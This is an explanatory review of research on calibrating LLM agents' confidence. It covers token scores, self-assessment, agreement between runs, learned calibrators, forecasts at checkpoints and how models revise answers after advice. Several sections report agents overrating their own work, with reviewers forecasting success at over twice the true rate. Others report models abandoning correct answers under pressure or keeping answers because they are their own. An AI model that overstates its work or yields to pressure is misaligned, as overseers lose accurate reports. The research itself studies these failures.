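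The uncertainty of a decision is its entropy given the earlier decisions, plus the mutual information between it and them. The mutual information measures how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces doubt about this one. Calculating it exactly would mean exploring every branch the agent might have taken. UProp instead samples several possible decisions at each step, follows one, and estimates the mutual information from how much the alternatives differed. With models such as GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3, it improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over combining the step-by-step scores of methods designed for single answers.

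The estimate can overstate inherited uncertainty because, in its final formula, the inherited part depends only on how different the earlier alternatives were from the one chosen, not on whether they would have led to a different next decision. For example, if an agent could have found the same page with either of two quite different searches, the formula would assign it inherited uncertainty it doesn't have.

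### Five models on four sets of tool-use tasks

Most of these tests used question answering, where the agent mainly looks things up. Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether confidence scores work for agents that hold conversations and change records. They used 200 multi-turn problems from BFCL-v4, a tool-use benchmark, and 278 from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline (50 tasks), a telecom company (114) or a retailer (114). Automatic checks decided whether each run succeeded, mainly by inspecting the final state of the records, and a language model helped grade some of the retail tasks.

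The five models were GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. Each attempted every task once with its most likely tokens, and Bouchard and Chauhan tried to predict whether that run had succeeded. They compared three sources of confidence:

- **Token scores** used the probabilities of the action tokens, combined across steps by several rules.
- **Self-assessment** gave the model the transcript up to its last action and asked whether the task had succeeded. The researchers read either P(True) or a stated probability.
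- **Agreement** compared the run with three more runs of the same task, sampled with some randomness.

The simplest useful measure of agreement between two runs is the number of action types they share divided by the number of types that either used. If one run searches, issues a refund and sends a message, and another only searches and sends a message, their agreement is 2/3. A more elaborate measure uses a separate language model to read both transcripts and judge whether the runs reached the same outcome.

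The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models. The token scores here use the length-normalized probability of each action.

| Score | BFCL-v4 | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, first step | 0.53–0.66 | 0.33–0.55 | 0.23–0.70 | 0.52–0.61 |
| Token score, last step | 0.36–0.56 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Token score, mean | 0.52–0.70 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.47–0.69 |
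| Token score, minimum | 0.45–0.68 | 0.37–0.59 | 0.24–0.60 | 0.52–0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.85 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.61–0.85 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Agreement on action types | 0.68–0.77 | 0.22–0.82 | 0.38–0.85 | 0.64–0.74 |

Token scores were somewhat useful on BFCL-v4 and unreliable elsewhere. Changing only the combining rule could turn a good score into one that was worse than chance. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the product of a step's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the run and 0.23 when taken from the first step alone.

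Reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.23 would give 0.77, but the direction changes with the task, so a developer would need graded runs from each domain to know whether to reverse the score. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum rule had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. Of 240 token-based results, 91 were below 0.5, and 21 of those had 95% intervals entirely below 0.5.

Bouchard and Chauhan also adapted the weighting idea of Zhao and colleagues. Over the fifteen combinations of model and customer-service domain, the best version averaged 0.434, worse than guessing. Weights from a statistical model of drift beat equal weights in only seven of the fifteen. The experiment didn't test the original method fairly, because the runs had no separate reasoning text to score and no hand-labelled steps. Still, the results suggest that the gains on question answering don't carry over easily.

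Self-assessment worked well on BFCL-v4, where P(True) had an AUROC of at least 0.75 for every model. On the airline tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66, so competence did not explain the difference. Calibration also varied widely. GPT-4o mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.05 on telecom tasks, while the ECE of self-assessments on airline and telecom tasks reached 0.56.

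Agreement between runs produced some of the best results. When a judge assessed agreement, the AUROC reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on telecom, where the model completed only 11% of tasks and the judge was mostly comparing failed runs. Failed runs can also agree, because a model may repeat the same bad plan. Across the customer-service tasks, the judge rated 95% of pairs of successful runs and 40% of pairs of failed runs as equivalent. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks in all four attempts, and for that model more agreement on action types was associated with less success.

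The paper summarises these families by taking the best score from each family for every combination of model and dataset, then averaging. This gives 0.628 for token scores, 0.691 for self-assessment and 0.705 for agreement on actions. The method favours families with many variants, and the main comparison included twelve token scores but only two self-assessments. It also selects the best score with hindsight, whereas a user has to choose one in advance. On the fifteen customer-service combinations, the best single token rule averaged 0.53, P(True) about 0.59 and judged agreement 0.68. Even choosing the best token rule for each combination with hindsight would have raised the token average only to 0.62.

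The 95% intervals on all these figures are wide, typically extending about 0.10 on either side, and about 0.17 in the eight combinations with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. P(True) for GPT-4o mini on telecom is 0.85, for example, but with only 12 successful runs the interval is 0.73 to 0.95. On airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. There is stronger evidence that the token scores are unstable than for how the alternatives rank.

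The choice between these measures may depend on how much extra computation each needs. Token scores need no further calls to the model and self-assessment needs one, while agreement requires running the task several more times. With one extra run instead of three, judged agreement averaged 0.63. Present evidence does not support resampling only the next action at each point, without continuing the run, as a substitute. For GPT-4o mini on airline tasks, this reached at most 0.59, although judged agreement over full runs reached only 0.65, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.81. Repeating a run is also impractical when its actions have real effects, such as issuing a refund.

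### Learning the combination from graded runs

If no fixed rule works everywhere, a developer can fit one to past runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It summarizes a run's log-probability record in 48 numbers, or features:

| Group | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change between steps | 19 | Largest fall in confidence from one step to the next |
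| First and last steps | 14 | Average confidence at the last step |
| Stability | 10 | How much token confidence varies within a step |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps |

A logistic regression turns the features $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability of success:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

Training fits the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to runs labeled as successes or failures. A "reduced" version penalizes non-zero weights, so it discards most features when data is scarce. It kept about eight features on Humanity's Last Exam.

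Zhang and colleagues used such a small model because graded runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 of them, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks that they trained for the same purpose. They tested it on eight benchmarks, with agents that wrote Python code to use tools. These are the results on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):

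| Confidence | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token confidence, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Holistic, reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

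On Humanity's Last Exam, the holistic method reduced ECE from 0.686 to 0.031 but raised AUROC only from 0.604 to 0.644. It learned that runs on this benchmark usually fail and lowered its confidence in nearly all of them, while hardly improving at distinguishing runs that would succeed from those that would fail. The Brier scores, 0.561 for last-step confidence and 0.090 for the holistic method, confirm this. If last-step confidence was too high throughout its range, subtracting 0.686 from every value would reduce its Brier score by 0.686², to the same 0.090 that the holistic method reached with 48 features.

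Temperature scaling could not make that correction because most runs here needed a confidence below 0.5. Platt scaling of the last-step score would have been a fairer baseline because it includes a constant like $b$. The features did improve the ranking on SimpleQA and GPQA, where AUROC was 0.05 and 0.09 higher, respectively, than with last-step confidence.

A calibrator moved to a new benchmark can rank runs as well as one trained there, even when its confidence is far from the actual success rate. Zhang and colleagues trained the reduced version on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. AUROC was 0.645, the same as after training on Humanity's Last Exam itself, but ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. Transfer worked better between similar tasks. Training on SimpleQA gave an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly below the 0.082 from training on HotpotQA directly.

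A broader training set helped somewhat. A calibrator trained on seven benchmarks was applied to GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.382 for last-step confidence and 0.142 for a calibrator trained on GAIA's own 165 tasks. Its AUROC was 0.647, below the GAIA-trained calibrator's 0.686. Its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time, so its forecasts carried little information about individual runs.

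Part of the signal comes from the length of the run. When the researchers pooled 3,446 runs from the seven benchmarks, a calibrator using all 48 features reached an AUROC of 0.843. One using only the five structural features, which count steps and tokens and use no probabilities, reached 0.783. Pooling inflates both figures, because a calibrator can do well by detecting which runs come from a hard benchmark.

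The method requires a model that returns log probabilities, which many newer closed models do not, and a few hundred accurately graded runs of similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts 90% to 95% of the time. Grading errors that frequent could shift the measured success rate by more than the 0.031 calibration error reported for Humanity's Last Exam. The method also uses features from the last step, so it can produce an estimate only after the agent has finished. The researchers suggest training versions on unfinished runs to give early warnings, but they did not test one.

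## Asking an agent whether it will succeed

Before, during or after a run, a developer can ask any agent how likely it is to succeed. Before the run, the agent has only the task description to go on and must estimate how hard the task is. Partway through, it can use the record of its work so far to assess whether it is making progress. Afterwards, it has to assess whether the finished result is correct.

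An agent's forecast at time $t$ should be $P(Y = 1 \mid I_t)$, where $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $I_t$ is the information available at that time. By the martingale property, the average forecast over all runs should stay constant, so an agent that completes 30% of its tasks should give forecasts that average 30% at the start, halfway through and at the end.

### Forecasts for 100 coding tasks

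*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose fixes change 107 lines of code on average. The models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer ones. A separate agent built on the same model made each forecast, and it could read and search the code but not run it.

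Before the run, the forecasting agent saw the task and the original code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it also saw the work so far. After the run, it saw the finished patch but not the record of how the first agent had produced it. The table gives the forecasts' average and AUROC. For the forecasts before the run and those with the bug-finding prompt, the average was calculated by adding the published overconfidence to the success rate.

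| When asked | GPT-5.2-Codex | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| At 25% | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| At 50% | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| At 75% | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
| After, bug-finding prompt | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |
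| Actual success rate | 35% | | 22% | | 27% | |

After the run, all three models forecast success at more than twice the true rate. Forecasts made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, even though the reviewer had also seen the patch, but the differences could easily be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% intervals for ranking were 0.49 to 0.78 before the run and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

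Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecast before the attempt was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the browser engine's exact name for the setting. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

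During the run, forecasts fell for 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's. These drops gave almost no information about which runs would succeed, because the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini's ranking improved during the run, but Gemini had only 22 successes.

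Claude's average then jumped from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% in the review, when it should have been 27% throughout. Differences between the two prompts may explain much of this, since the one used during the run included unfinished work and a question about signs of confusion, while the one used for the review included only a tidy result.

### Looking for bugs

The bug-finding prompt instructs the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before making a forecast. In one task, a patch that ultimately failed added a field to the list that a library catalogue fetches from its search index. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

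ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But any prompt that lowers all forecasts will improve the calibration of an overconfident model, even if the reviewer finds nothing. Kaddour and colleagues compared how far forecasts fell for patches that passed and patches that failed, to separate this effect from better discrimination.

| Model | Fall for passing patches | Fall for failing patches |
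|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

GPT's forecasts fell by almost the same amount for passing and failing patches, so the prompt did not help it tell them apart. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more for failing patches, as they would if the prompt helped, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

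For GPT, Platt scaling of the ordinary review gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The ordinary review also cost less, at $0.23 per task instead of $0.52. However, Platt scaling has to be fitted on graded runs, and because the AUROC was 0.58, the corrected forecasts were probably all fairly close to 35%.

Using each model's overall success rate as the forecast for every task would have scored better than the model's own reviews. This constant forecast has a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, compared with 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 for reviews with the bug-finding prompt. Nobody knows the exact rate in advance, but a developer with a record of similar tasks could estimate it.

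Asking several models is not much of a safeguard either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the run on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's.

### Newer models

Later models vary more in how overconfident they are. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success before they attempted two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

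*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to grade their finished work on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. The agents estimated their score on hidden tests from 0 to 100, rather than their probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to runs that scored below 50.

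Claude Opus 5 usually predicted a lower score than it earned, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86 on runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. Its average score was 96.8, which left almost no room to predict too high on most tasks, so this isn't strong evidence of better self-knowledge. On one very hard task, rebuilding the PHP language, Opus 5 and Sol both predicted around 70 but scored 7 and 14.5.

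### Calibration at checkpoints

A monitor that can stop a run needs forecasts that are calibrated while the run is still going. To measure this, Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). They compute ECE over checkpoints instead of answers, comparing the forecast at each checkpoint with the run's final outcome.

Pooling checkpoints this way can hide large errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 50% chance of success at the start of 100 runs, and 60 succeed. Thirty of those runs reach a later checkpoint, where the agent again forecasts 50%, but only five of them succeed. The success rate across all 130 checkpoints is 65/130, or 50%, so TC-ECE is zero, even though the forecast was 10 points too low at the start and 33 points too high at the later checkpoint. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a signed gap for each step, which is the average forecast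 minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step.

They compared the agents' stated forecasts with a baseline, a logistic regression that uses only the step number and the fixed step limit. They ran one agent on 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question, and two agents on ALFWorld household tasks, with at most fifty steps per task.

| Agent and task | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | Early gap | Late gap |
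|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The baseline has an advantage in calibration because it was fitted to graded runs. Ranking is a fairer comparison, but its result depended on the task. On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked checkpoints slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked them far better, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the step limit. Llama's forecasts were higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

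In August 2026, Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its forecasts ranked checkpoints clearly better than the step number, whose AUROC was 0.495, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, twice that of the older Qwen model. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.25 at early steps and 0.61 at late ones. The late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints.

Late overconfidence appeared in all four experiments. Qwen's HotpotQA results suggest that this happens because the agent barely lowers its forecast as a run gets longer. Its average forecast was about 49% at the first step and 45% at the sixth, while the success rate of the runs still going fell from 66% to 13%. A correction fitted to the pooled checkpoints reduced TC-ECE to a seemingly excellent 0.028, but left the gaps between forecasts and success rates late in runs almost unchanged.

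Confidence in single actions was no better as a warning of failure. On ALFWorld, an expert planner identified the first action that set the agent back in a run. Both agents had stated about 85% confidence in that action on average, and at most a tenth of those runs succeeded.

### When forecasts become informative

For agents that search the web, stated confidence predicts success much better at the last step than earlier in the run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded stated confidence at every step in five open-weight models, the largest of them Kimi K2.6, on three sets of research questions. The average AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through the run, still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, and 0.85 at the last step. Token-probability scores did no better at the halfway point.

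Agents often change direction during a search, and their confidence in an abandoned direction does little to predict whether the final answer is right. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents explicitly changed direction at least once in 87% of runs. After the last change, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose steadily. The forecasts were still too high, averaging 77% halfway and 65% at the end, though only about a third of the answers were right.

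Warnings came earlier in command-line tasks, where AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. Li and colleagues note that commands change files, so an agent can't drop an approach as easily as it can drop a search. By the end of these runs, AUROC reached 0.79 to 0.87, far above the 0.51 to 0.58 for the ordinary reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that these agents had seen the output of their own commands, while the reviewers saw only a patch they could not run.

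A high AUROC partway through a run can still mislead, because the forecast may reflect only how easy the task is or how near the run is to its end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) controls for both by comparing several attempts at the same task at the same step. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards that compare its confidence at each step with the run's final outcome. On recorded ALFWorld runs, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68, but a score based only on step number and output length reached 0.79.

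When Hathidara trained the agent on live ALFWorld runs, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for training that rewarded only the format. Most of this gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task remained difficult. Stated confidence may therefore be more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent than for deciding when to interrupt it.

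### How tool results change confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that a tool's effect on stated confidence depends on what the tool returns. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a search tool for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. For the questions the model got wrong, the table shows its average stated confidence with no tool, with a tool, and after reinforcement learning in using the tool.

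| Questions | Tool | No tool | With tool | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, while Python lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may mistake relevant-looking text for support. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the two tools were tested on different kinds of question. Confidence on the mathematics problems also started near its maximum, so it had little room to rise.

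Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state better confidence. The RLCR reward, which had left accuracy almost unchanged on single answers, reduced the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on Natural Questions from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under RLCR, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong one. Their alternative removes this overlap. With stated confidence $q$ and positive constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the reward is

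$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever confidence the agent states. Accuracy was 45.5%, and ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303, which is still a large error. RLCR had reached 0.091, so the agent kept its accuracy but was less well calibrated than with RLCR. Xuan and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

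### Feeding confidence back to the agent

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses stated confidence to change what the agent does next. At each step, the agent writes an action, its confidence and a short explanation of its doubts. The method, AUQ, keeps all three in memory so that the agent can take earlier doubts into account at later steps.

If confidence falls below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1, the agent reflects before acting. A new prompt asks it to address the doubts it has just described, and it proposes three alternatives. AUQ adds up the confidence given for each distinct action, divides by three, and selects the action with the highest score. If two proposals are to open a drawer, at 0.9 and 0.7, and one is to open a cupboard, at 0.95, the drawer is selected because it scores 0.53 and the cupboard 0.32. When the highest score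 is still below the threshold, an agent working from a shortened memory loads its full history and reflects again. Any disagreement triggers this step, because the score cannot exceed 0.67 when only two of the three proposals agree.

| Method | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Confidence kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
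| Both (AUQ) | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| Several samples, no use of confidence | 69.5% | 37.1% |

WebShop is a simulated online store. Most of the improvement came from reflection, and sampling alone achieved more than half of it. Memory improved calibration more than success. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the last step's confidence on ALFWorld from 0.306 to 0.109, while the full method reduced it to 0.174.

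Reflection also raised the agent's confidence in runs that failed, often by more than in runs that succeeded. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Delusion Gap". They report that AUQ corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and lost 3.6% of its successes, but these figures match the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld only if they are percentages of all tasks. In that case, AUQ corrected about 39% of the failures and lost about 6% of the successes.

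Li and colleagues reproduced AUQ on their research questions and compared it with a simpler rule, under which an agent that finishes with confidence below 90% starts again with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy than AUQ for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three sets of questions. This fits their finding that low confidence predicts failure better at the end of a run than halfway through. At the halfway point, 68% of runs with confidence below 80% went on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, 95% of runs below that threshold had failed, but they accounted for only 46% of all failures. Restarting is practical only when the agent's actions have no lasting effects.

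## Measuring resistance to advice

When someone disagrees with a model, its confidence should fall by an amount that depends on how reliable that person is. In a 2025 experiment, Kumaran and colleagues measured this by comparing the change in a model's confidence after advice with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

### Two prompts and an invented adviser

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. One question asks whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the true value, which kept the model's accuracy at about 75%. Each test had four steps:

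1. The model answers "a" or "b". The researchers read the logits of the two letters and convert them to a confidence, after temperature scaling.
2. A new prompt repeats the question and either shows the model its answer or replaces it with "xx".
3. The same prompt reports what another language model answered and how often that model is right, from 50% to 100%. The advice agrees, disagrees or is replaced by "xx".
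4. The model gives a final answer, and the researchers again read its confidence in its original choice.

The adviser was fictional, so Kumaran and colleagues could choose its answer and accuracy. Gemma answered every question under all 36 combinations of these conditions. Unlike a person, a model has no record of its earlier answer unless the prompt includes it, so the researchers could measure how the model responded to advice with and without that answer in the prompt.

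### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. An adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with 30% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so disagreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3/7. A confidence of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, therefore falls to odds of 12 to 7, or 0.63, as calculated earlier. Agreement multiplies the odds by 7/3, which raises confidence to 0.90. Disagreement should therefore lower confidence by 0.17, and agreement should raise it by 0.10. Because these amounts differ, a model whose confidence changes more after disagreement is not necessarily biased, and each change has to be compared with the one Bayes' rule gives for that advice.

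Under the same rule, a model choosing between two options should switch to the adviser's answer only if its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so the advice should never change the model's answer.

### Two opposite biases

The table shows how far the final confidence in the original answer was above (+) or below (−) the Bayesian value, on average.

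| Advice | Original answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 12B kept almost exactly the right confidence when its answer was hidden and it received no advice. Seeing its own answer made it overconfident by 0.21, even though the answer provides no new evidence about a city's latitude. Seeing the answer also reduced how often the model changed its mind, from 32.5% to 13.1% averaged over all types of advice, and from 85.0% to 39.2% when the advice contradicted its answer.

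The opposite bias appeared when the answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed. Confidence then moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.10 times when the adviser agreed. This ratio was calculated for each question, so it can become very large when the correct change is tiny, such as from 0.99 to 0.98. The average shortfall of 0.30 is less sensitive to such cases and also shows a large overreaction.

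The clearest evidence is the confidence level below which Gemma changed its hidden answer more than half the time. This threshold was 0.77 for an adviser said to be right 50% of the time, 0.92 for one at 60% and 0.96 for one at 70%, when it should have been 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Gemma therefore responded to the 50% adviser as if it were right 77% of the time.

The benchmark assumes that the adviser is equally accurate on every question, which may be wrong. According to the prompt, the adviser had been trained on the same data, so it would probably do better on questions that Gemma found easy. If it were right 90% of the time on those, its disagreement should lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.68, not 0.89. Some large drops in confidence may therefore be more reasonable than they seem, but variation in the adviser's accuracy hardly explains the response to the 50% adviser.

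In the 2026 version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues describe these biases as two competing mechanisms. Their effects can cancel out in an average. When Gemma 3 27B saw its own answer and received contrary advice, its average confidence was almost perfect for this reason. GPT-4o overreacted to contrary advice more strongly, and it changed 83.8% of its answers when they were visible and 87.9% when they were hidden. Its confidence also fell by 0.15 when its answer was hidden and no advice was given, so about half of its shortfall of 0.31 may come from being asked again.

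OpenAI's o1-preview did not return logits, but after contrary advice it also changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (36.2%) than when it was hidden (81.8%). A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed, so its results provide little evidence about either bias.

### Copying and ownership

A model might keep a visible answer because it copies text from the prompt. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly. They then put the wrong answer in the prompt as if the model had given it. The model changed this answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer, so it wasn't blindly copying. But the mistake was easy to detect on this task, and copying might still play a part when the model is unsure, as it often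 was about latitudes.

The bias might also have arisen because models favour anything in the prompt over facts they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained both the answer and the facts needed to check it. Models still changed their answers less often when those answers were visible (17.2%) than when they were hidden (33.2%).

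The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, with rates of 33.2% for visible answers and 31.3% for hidden ones. This suggests that the model gives an answer extra weight because it is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* supports this with tests on six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence reduced overconfidence without retraining.

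### Why a rate of changed answers is not enough

Studies of how models respond to disagreement often report only how many answers changed. The invented cases below show why that count can mislead. In each, an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the model.

| Confidence before | Bayesian value | Confidence after | Answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Kept | Justified confidence |
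| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.58 | Kept | Rigidity |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.39 | Changed | Openness to evidence |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.40 | Changed | Giving way to pressure |

A model that responded as in the first and third rows would change half its answers, as would one that responded as in the second and fourth. Telling the two models apart requires measuring their confidence before the advice, the strength of the advice and the size of the change.

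Even the size of the change can combine two different errors. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, separate the weight a model gives its earlier belief from the effect of new evidence. With two possible answers, their rule becomes

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=w\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+e$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the confidence before and after, $w$ is the weight on the earlier belief and $e$ is the effect of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, $w$ is 1, and $e$ is −0.85 when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Kawada and Kellis gave models proposed answers to arithmetic problems, attributed to a tool or a user, and found values of $w$ between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. Once another answer arrived, these models gave their earlier beliefs too little weight.

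This could explain why Gemma overreacted mainly to contrary advice. Suppose $w$ is 0.4 and a model gives all advice twice its proper weight. Starting from 0.8, agreeing advice would raise its confidence to 0.90, which is correct. Contrary advice would lower it to 0.24, when the correct value is 0.63. The model would look especially sensitive to contradiction even though it gave both kinds of advice the same weight. Fitting both weights to the latitude data would test this.

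Kawada and Kellis also found that models could recognise bad advice and still follow it. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had rejected when asked only to check them.

### How far the result travels

The latitude questions are simple, the adviser's accuracy is stated exactly, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The biases are not specific to geography. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's responses on four-choice factual questions, and it also predicted Gemma's responses to grade-school mathematics well. But both tests were multiple choice, and Gemma had to reply with a single option. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that reply length affects whether a challenge leads a model to correct itself or give in, so these results may not apply to models that can reason before replying.

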